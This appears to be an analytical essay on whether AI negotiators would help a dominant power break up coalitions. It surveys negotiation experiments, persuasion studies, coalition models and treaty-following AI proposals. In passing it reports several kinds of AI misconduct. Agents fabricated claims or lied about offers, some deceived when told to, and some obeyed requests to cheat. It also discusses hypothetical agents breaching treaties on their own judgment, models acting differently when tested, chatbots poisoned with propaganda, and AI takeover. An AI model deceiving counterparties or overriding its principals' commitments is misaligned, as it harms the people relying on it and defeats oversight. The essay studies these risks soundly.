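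Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In the main run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. These agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. In two other runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, which made it possible to measure the advantage of having a stronger agent.

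Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price across all the runs was $12. In one run, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while in another, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

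The employees didn't notice much of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, without knowing which was which. That split could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing.

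The model an agent ran on mattered more than its instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether its items sold or at what price, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

Anthropic calls this a pilot with a self-selected group. The participants were colleagues trading household objects, with little reason to check whether they could have got three dollars more. A trade ministry would look much harder at a tariff deal, and it could compare the terms with those other countries had announced. The agents also made things up. For example, one claimed it had been busy moving into a new home.

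### Stronger agents and better-informed agents

Other experiments also find large differences between models. Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied consumer negotiations conducted entirely by AI agents and found wide gaps in performance, with some agents exceeding their budgets or accepting unreasonable deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) matched leading models against five opponents each, and neither side knew the other's valuation.

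OpenAI's o3 did especially well as a seller in those trials, keeping a large share of the gains while still reaching agreement often. It opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at around twice theirs, and then conceded enough to close the deal. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash walked away from more negotiations, and when it did make a deal, it settled quickly and got less.

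Many models seem to underuse a strong bargaining position. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers and sellers with different degrees of patience bargained over supply contracts. In theory, the side that loses less by waiting should get more of the gains. When the seller had this advantage, the buyer should have received 13% to 20%, but AI buyers got about half. When the buyer had it, the buyer should have received nearly 90%, but AI buyers fell about 20 percentage points short.

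Smaller models can be erratic as well. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) finds that several of OpenAI's small models consistently favoured either the buyer or the seller, whatever the circumstances. Some also lied about having alternative offers, whereas Activision had at least been considering its own store when it bargained with Google. Such lies may work once, but they become risky when the other side can check them.

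A divider's main hope for AI, though, is that it will learn what each member wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested how much that knowledge helps an AI negotiator. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The study ran 100 trials under each set of rules. A score of 0 meant an agent's walk-away point, and 1 meant its ideal deal.

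| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss could be chance, given the variation between trials, but the results show no sign that the list helped the seller. The buyer also gained very little from having the list.

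Cosentino and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but then gave the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. A good negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants a long warranty will charge for it, whereas the informed sellers tended to hand it over. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about price.

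Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The proposals looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. When each agent knew the other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

The results held with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, but both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the information they have. The sellers also knew the buyers' priorities but not their reservation prices (the worst deals they would accept), which are more useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an AI agent would do with a reservation price.

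### Bargaining with several players

Splitting a coalition means dealing with several parties whose decisions affect one another. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built games from a climate negotiation exercise in which parties make binding commitments one after another. They tried several computer methods for playing these games, and which one did best depended on the game's structure.

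Researchers have long studied non-binding negotiations using Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and may break any promise. Meta's CICERO system competed successfully against human players in 2022, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). But Diplomacy also rewards skill at planning moves, so CICERO's success doesn't prove that it was unusually good at making alliances.

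O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, designed a simpler conquest game to put more weight on bargaining. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. Players see only the land they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation and place up to two troops on an opponent's territory as support. These troops work much like side payments, but the recipient doesn't have to do what it promised in return.

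Forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI agents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents in all four seats. They drew these agents from six models of varying strength and separately tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best.

| | Humans | Mixed AI agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
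| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Different opponents approached | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |
| Deals closed without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The humans talked to more opponents than the mixed agents did and were more willing to attack someone they had negotiated with. They also made simpler deals, gave away much less and walked out more often. The paper is inconsistent about how many of their negotiations the humans closed, with 83.5% in its results and 73.5% in its introduction, but both figures are well below the mixed agents' 94%.

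O'Neill and colleagues describe humans as significantly less reliable partners, but the difference is significant only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between humans and the mixed agents, 65.4% against 70.2%, could easily be chance. Gemini won about as often as the humans while keeping more of its agreements, so winning didn't require breaking as many promises as the humans did.

O'Neill and colleagues then changed how one agent behaved and replayed the game from 162 starting positions.

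| Change to one agent | Games won | Effect on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | Could not make alliances |
| Told to deal with one opponent | 16.7% | Kept more agreements |
| Told to push for better terms | 30.9% | Accepted fewer first offers |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% | Won about twice as many promises of troops per deal |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Sent deceptive messages in 83% of negotiations, up from 21% |

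The drop for the agent with a single partner may be chance, but the other changes in win rate are statistically significant. It clearly helped to be able to negotiate. A few lines of instruction to be more demanding or less honest also helped, which suggests that these models had more bargaining ability than they used by default. In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions achieved little. The colleagues' agents may have had less to gain from pressure, since most of their trades involved one cheap object whose owner wanted to get rid of it.

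Deception worked in this game, but the conditions favoured it. The victims were other AI agents, which accepted most proposals unchanged, and no agent carried its reputation into another game against the same opponents. By contrast, Napoleon's offer of Hanover to Britain was still damaging his relations with Prussia months later.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied whether groups of AI agents stay together. In 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, agents sorted themselves into teams for a task. The researchers counted a set of teams as stable if no agent would rather move to another team. With ordinary instructions, 42% of the outcomes were stable, compared with 73% when the instructions took the agents through comparing teams step by step.

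They attribute much of the instability to inconsistency. An agent that chooses differently when given the same choice twice can destabilize a team even if nobody has offered it anything. That could matter if coalition members ever let AI agents negotiate for them. But the models tested are old, and nobody in the experiment was trying to break the teams apart.

### Tailored arguments and tailored prices

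AI could also help a divider tailor its case to each member. The largest study of this kind of persuasion found that tailoring adds little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how much each conversation changed their opinions.

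Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it in how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. The most persuasive models mainly offered more facts and evidence, but they also got more of those facts wrong. For a divider that needs coalition members to believe its next promise, the gain in persuasion would not be worth the added errors.

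A smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), points the other way. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and tested several ways of personalising the argument, so their estimate deserves more weight.

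Neither study involved people negotiating for a government. A voter gives up nothing by changing an opinion after a ten-minute chat, whereas a minister who leaves a coalition may lose an ally. Ministers also have advisers whose job is to find the flaws in a foreign power's arguments.

A tailored payment might matter more than a tailored argument. Companies have measured how much they gain from knowing the most each customer would pay, which is the commercial equivalent of a reservation price. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges businesses to advertise jobs. They offered new customers random prices, used the results to predict what each kind of business would pay, and then tested the resulting prices on other customers.

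Charging everyone the best single price raised ZipRecruiter's expected profit by 55% compared with the price it had been using. Personalised prices raised it by a further 19%. Knowing about individual customers was therefore valuable, but most of the improvement came from discovering that the company had been charging everyone too little. Over 60% of customers would have been better off with personalised prices than with the best single price, because the company could charge less to those who would otherwise have refused.

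ZipRecruiter could learn from thousands of similar businesses that had no reason to hide what they would pay. A dominant power trying to split a coalition has only a handful of governments to study, and they differ from one another and may well bluff.

### What nobody has tested in public

These experiments don't show that AI can split a real alliance. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft. Seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, and the other five dealt with real-world subjects such as wargames, escalation and territorial disputes.

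Their search covered work up to April 2026 and relied mostly on titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some studies. Governments may also have run secret tests. The best data for such tests would be records of real negotiations, which states least want to share.

Newer work hasn't closed the gap. In *TradeWar* (October 2026), AI agents conduct trade negotiations that adapt as they go. The paper describes its setting as stylised and anonymised, and states that its results are not meant to predict real events or guide policy.

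A closer test would give one agent a coalition to break up and the means to pay its members. The members would need something to lose if the others left, and a way to compare the offers they received. None of the experiments above combined these features. In Project Deal, buyers weren't harmed when someone else made a purchase. The players in *Cooperate to Compete* could reward one another with troops, but only one of them could win, so they had no lasting coalition to defend.

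Pozniak and Sania also point out that simulations rarely check whether an agreement lasts. Project Deal took a week, and the employees then met to hand over their goods, so nobody had to rely on a long-term promise.

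## Whether better modelling would change the outcome

If AI systems become much better at estimating what each member of a coalition would accept, the benefit to a divider will depend on how much worse it does without those estimates. In the earlier example of a coalition with three members and a quorum of two, better estimates would not help. The divider already knew that every member valued the coalition at 10, so it could break the coalition for 20.

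### What it is worth to know each member's price

Now suppose each member values the coalition at 6 or 14 with equal probability, so the average is still 10. Only the member knows its own value. As before, a member leaves if the divider pays it as much as the coalition is worth to it. A divider that can't tell the members apart must offer two of them 14 each, or 28 in total, to be sure of success. One that can tell them apart pays the two that value the coalition least.

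| Members that value the coalition at 6 | Chance | Cost of the two cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 12 |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 12 |
| One | 3 in 8 | 20 |
| None | 1 in 8 | 28 |

The informed divider pays 17 on average, 11 less than the uninformed one. Differences between members therefore make a coalition cheaper to break if the divider can see them and more expensive if it can't.

A budget of 20 is enough for the informed divider in seven cases out of eight. An uninformed divider with the same budget could offer 14 to one member and 6 to another, but it could be sure of success only if the second member would accept 6, which is true half the time.

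Imperfect forecasts are still useful. Suppose an AI system is right about each member four times in five, and the divider offers 6 to a member marked as cheap and 14 to one of the others. If the system marks at least one member as cheap, the divider succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise the divider has to guess, and succeeds 20% of the time. The overall success rate is 72.5%, so this fairly rough forecast provides 60% of the benefit of a perfect one.

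The divider could also learn each member's price by haggling. It could offer everyone 6 and raise the offer to 14 only for those that refused. If the members answered honestly, it would pay no more than if it had known their prices from the start. But a member that would settle for 6 can refuse and hope for 14, just as Cass had reason to exaggerate how much it needed the river. Better modelling is therefore most useful when members bluff and the divider has no time to wait them out.

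### More offers, made faster

AI could also let a dominant power bargain with far more people. Google offered custom deals to 22 game developers, and AI agents could have approached thousands, though Google had little reason to pay developers whose departure would not have hurt it. Governments are a more promising target because they contain ministries, parties and regions with different interests. Cortés benefited from a quarrel between two Tlaxcalan houses, and a dominant power with AI could look for similar quarrels in every member state of a coalition at once.

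Kokotajlo argues that an AI would only have to be about as cunning, relative to its opponents, as the conquistadors were relative to theirs. It wouldn't need to be able to persuade anyone of anything. It might not need much information at the start either, since Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he invaded and learned about its power centres and conflicts as he went. But he learned much of this from the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons for telling him. An AI that relied on local informants would also be getting its information from people with their own motives.

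Better modelling might also help the divider find better things to offer. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI tools could find mutually beneficial agreements that negotiators would otherwise miss, perhaps by simulating thousands of hours of negotiation. It presents this as a benefit to society, but a deal that benefits both its parties can still harm the members left behind. If the divider finds something that is worth 14 to a member and costs only 5 to provide, it can win over two such members for 10 instead of 28.

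Speed would matter too. Sellers in the Copenhagen experiment did best when they approached buyers one at a time, but in diplomacy, approaching coalition members one at a time gives the others time to confer. In August 1939 Ribbentrop got Hitler's consent to give up two Latvian ports in less than three hours. AI agents could complete a series of negotiations in that time, but only if governments let them make binding commitments. Where a cabinet or parliament has to approve a deal, the other members may still have days or months to respond.

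### What a divider would still lack

Better knowledge doesn't help a divider that can't provide what a member wants. In one case out of eight, even a divider that knows every price needs 28. Britain and France couldn't give the Soviet army access to Poland in 1939, and Cornwallis couldn't promise to protect the Nizam from the Marathas. Even a perfect model of Stalin or the Nizam would have added little to what the negotiators had already heard.

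In the other cases too, members' main demands were often known, but their intentions were harder to read. Google wasn't sure whether Activision would really open a store, and for much of 1939 Germany didn't know whether the Soviet Union was serious about a deal. AI might have helped answer both questions, since Activision and the Soviet Union had reason to disguise their intentions, but Google and Germany got their deals without it.

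A divider also has to use what it knows. In the car-sale experiment, AI sellers that knew the buyer's priorities tended to make concessions without getting anything in return. Newer systems may well bargain better, and this weakness is likely to shrink faster than a shortage of money or territory.

In theory, a divider that makes secret offers also can't rely on paying two members so that the third follows. A member that knows the divider has AI agents talking to every government will assume that its partners have received offers too. It might then rush to settle before they do, or it might call them and compare terms. Its choice probably depends on how much the members trusted one another beforehand.

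### When the members have AI too

Coalition members could use AI to work out what the divider is planning. In the model by Che and colleagues, a bystander joins the coalition once its risk of being the next target reaches 60%, but wishful thinking can raise that threshold to 80%. If an AI adviser made the evidence harder to ignore, so that the bystander could play down the risk by only a tenth instead of by half, the threshold would fall to about 63%. A state with a 74% chance of being the next target would then join instead of staying out.

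This assumes that leaders listen to the adviser. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings in 1941, and he might have dismissed an AI's warning too. Understanding the divider's aims more accurately could also weaken a coalition. Some dividers really want only one thing, and their other neighbours would learn that they could safely stay out.

AI could help coalition members act together as well as see the danger. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists as a possible benefit that larger groups could coordinate to avoid exploitation by a small few. It describes systems that would interview many participants at once and draft a common position, and an AI auditor that could inspect one party's confidential records and tell another whether the first party was keeping an agreement. Coalition members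 could use such an auditor to check one another for separate deals. The piece warns that bad actors could use the same tools. A power trying to split a coalition could use them to manage its own side.

Some of the obstacles to division would remain even if only the divider had advanced AI.

| Obstacle for the divider | Do members need comparable AI? |
|---|---|
| It can't afford or deliver what a member wants | No |
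| Members don't believe its promises | No |
| It already knows the prices, so AI adds little | No |
| Members suspect that it is making secret offers | No, though AI could help them find proof |
| Members recognise its wider aims | Sometimes, if it hides them with the help of AI |
| Members compare offers before answering | Yes, if it can close deals within hours |
| Members hide their own prices | Probably |

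It is unclear how large a gap in AI would be decisive. Kokotajlo suggests that one AI system could take over a world full of lesser ones even if it were not much better than the rest. A coalition member with the weaker system might not realise it needed help, just as people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't notice that they got worse prices.

The dominant power trying to split a coalition may also supply its members' AI. A government that relied on American models to study American intentions could lose access to them when it most needed it, as the restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest. Members might also doubt the models' advice. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could keep states to their agreements, points out that a developer can steer a model's answers through further training, hidden instructions or filters.

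Outsiders can influence a model too. The article describes the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian news articles a day, probably to get their claims into chatbots' answers. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A divider could try the same method to make its aims look limited. Members would therefore benefit from using systems from several developers and keeping some human experts who could disagree with those systems.

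### Disunity that nobody pays for

A divider may not have to pay anyone if the coalition's members misjudge their own interests. Park and Tegmark (2023) made an early argument of this kind, about people whose work AI might replace, in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They wanted to explain why artists and writers who were already losing income got so little help from people whose jobs still looked safe.

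In their model, a movement to restrict AI fights a series of battles against a movement to spread it. If the movement to restrict AI is split into m parts, its chance of winning overall is:

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

Here n is the number of parts on the other side, and s is how much stronger that side is in total. A simpler formula, m/(m + n), applies when sm = n. Against a united opponent twice as strong, the movement wins 33% of the time if it is united, 24% if it is split in two and 17% if it is split in three. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

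Each member makes a sacrifice as soon as it unites with the others, whereas the benefits of winning come later. A member agrees to unite only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the present value of those benefits, is at least as large as the sacrifice. Joining the two halves of the movement raises its chance of winning by about 9.5 percentage points, so the present value of victory has to be at least 10.5 times the sacrifice.

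Park and Tegmark derive five causes of disunity from this condition. Members may care little about the future (myopia), underestimate the harm they face (naivety) or expect to gain if the other side wins (collaborationism). They may also think the other side is too strong to beat (defeatism) or too weak to worry about (complacency). Accurate forecasts could correct naivety, defeatism and complacency, which are mistakes about the facts. A divider could use AI to encourage the same mistakes, with a different message for each group. Forecasts would help less with myopia and collaborationism, which may reflect what a member wants.

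The conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The threat has to be large enough that greater unity always helps, and every member has to consent. One refusal is therefore enough to prevent unity, but no member can let the others unite and then share the benefits without contributing. Real movements don't need everyone's consent, and many people do leave the work to others. The model also has no side payments, so it complements the models of bribery.

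The evidence is suggestive at best. Park and Tegmark quote remarks by AI executives that could encourage each of the five attitudes, but accept that these don't prove an intent to divide anyone. Their most relevant historical example is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group created by the packaging industry and its associates. It presented waste as a problem of individual behaviour, which separated environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. Their military examples are less relevant because they concern scattered armies rather than members choosing to leave a coalition. Napoleon separated his opponents' forces in Italy in 1796–97, but the Ottomans in the First Balkan War and the Italians in North Africa in the Second World War had spread out their own troops.

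The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 shows that a threatened group can act in time. The writers' union won significant protections against AI after 146 days on strike. But the writers already had an organisation that could call a strike and sign a contract for all its members, which workers in most threatened occupations don't have.

### Promises that an AI would keep

AI might change the outcome most by making a divider's promises more believable, though it could also make them less believable. States and companies act through agents, and *Law-Following AI 3* argues that others will be very reluctant to sign an agreement with a party that can't show its AI agents will comply. *Treaty-Following AI* uses the word "henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their government but not to the law. Such an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it judged that this would help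 its government. Other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that someone had.

The article also cites experiments in which AI agents obeyed requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. Human officials sometimes refuse, resign or talk to the press, which makes a secret betrayal risky. A divider that replaced them with obedient AI agents would lose that restraint, so others should trust its promises less.

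The article's solution is to build agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the relevant clauses, consider how to interpret them and consult any rulings by the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if that risk exceeded an agreed level. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes a similar safeguard for domestic law, under which a government's agents would refuse unlawful orders before any harm occurred. Wellesley could stretch Pitt's India Act because Parliament did little to enforce it, but this would have been harder if his staff had refused to help.

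Treaty-following agents could address the fear that kept Cass from trusting Dorn. When a country that leads in AI promises to share the benefits, countries behind it may worry that it will break the promise as its lead grows. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that suitably designed agents could make such promises nearly irrevocable.

The other side would still have to check that the agents were treaty-following and stayed that way. Governments could publish the treaty and their agents' instructions, but this wouldn't prove that the agents were using them. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A state could also give a forbidden task to another department whose agents had no such limits. The article proposes that the parties could test the agents until both accept their answers, but a government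 could still install different agents after the tests.

### A superintelligence that refuses to crush middle powers

In 2026 Forethought published a plan that relies on a much stronger version of this idea. It assumes that American companies will probably be the first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that the United States might then produce 99% of the world's economic output. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* presents the same plan as a way for middle powers to avoid "getting trounced". The plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

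Under the plan, middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could, above all by securing access to the best AI. They could host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also need a believable alternative, which means being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States cut them off. Later, they might demand kill switches to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word.

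They would then use this leverage to insist that the superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. Davidson thinks either stage could be enough by itself.

On the optimistic view, the United States would give up little, since it doesn't need to conquer its allies. Davidson also gives a pessimistic view, in which the promise would require an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". The promise would bind the United States only if it couldn't escape by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one to replace it, passing new laws or sending the army to destroy the data centres. Americans might well refuse to give up that much control, especially if they weren't sure the AI was safe.

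Verification would be hard because the middle powers would need to know both how the developers trained the AI and whether humans and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares the second question to predicting "who would win this civil war". An AI also can't bind a government until it holds real power, and by then the middle powers may have lost the leverage to demand anything. Davidson therefore wants them to push early, for example by demanding to see the rules that govern AI in the American government.

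The plan also depends on middle powers sticking together, and it doesn't explain how they would. One reader asked whether they would remain a bloc or each deal with the United States separately. A country can take most of the early steps alone, such as hosting data centres or investing in AI companies, and each step could be part of a separate deal. The threat to supply China would need several countries to act together, because each controls only part of the chip supply chain. Washington might defeat it by offering one of them especially good terms.

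The rules for the kill switches would matter for the same reason. If every ally had to agree to their use, the United States could block it by winning over only one. Letting each ally act alone would force the United States to satisfy all of them, but it would also let a single reckless government start a disaster.

### How a binding promise could divide

A binding promise by the divider not to take anything later would protect the members of a coalition, but it could also make them readier to leave. Suppose that each of the three members values the coalition at 10 and thinks there is an even chance that the divider will take another 20 from that member once the coalition is gone. Each would then want 20 to leave, 10 for the lost coalition and 10 for the expected later loss. With the promise, each would want only 10, and the cost of buying two members would fall from 40 to 20. The Nizam's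 trust in British restraint may have had a similar effect in 1790.

If the promise covers all the middle powers, even those that receive no payment are safe from attack after the coalition fails. They lose a group that could have bargained over trade or access to technology, but they keep their independence.

A promise that covers only the countries that make a deal can endanger all the others. In the model by Che and colleagues, a breakable non-aggression treaty exposed one state to attack and later endangered the state that had signed it. If the attacker couldn't break its promise, the state that signed would be completely safe and have no reason to help its neighbour, which would still face a 96% chance of attack.

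The content of the promise also matters, because an AI that refused to attack anyone might still help its government impose tariffs or cut off access to its models. A divider could keep using those threats to obtain separate deals. Davidson also suggests training a superintelligence to guarantee middle powers equal access to the best AI. That would limit division more directly, because the United States could no longer reward a country for leaving the others by offering it better access.
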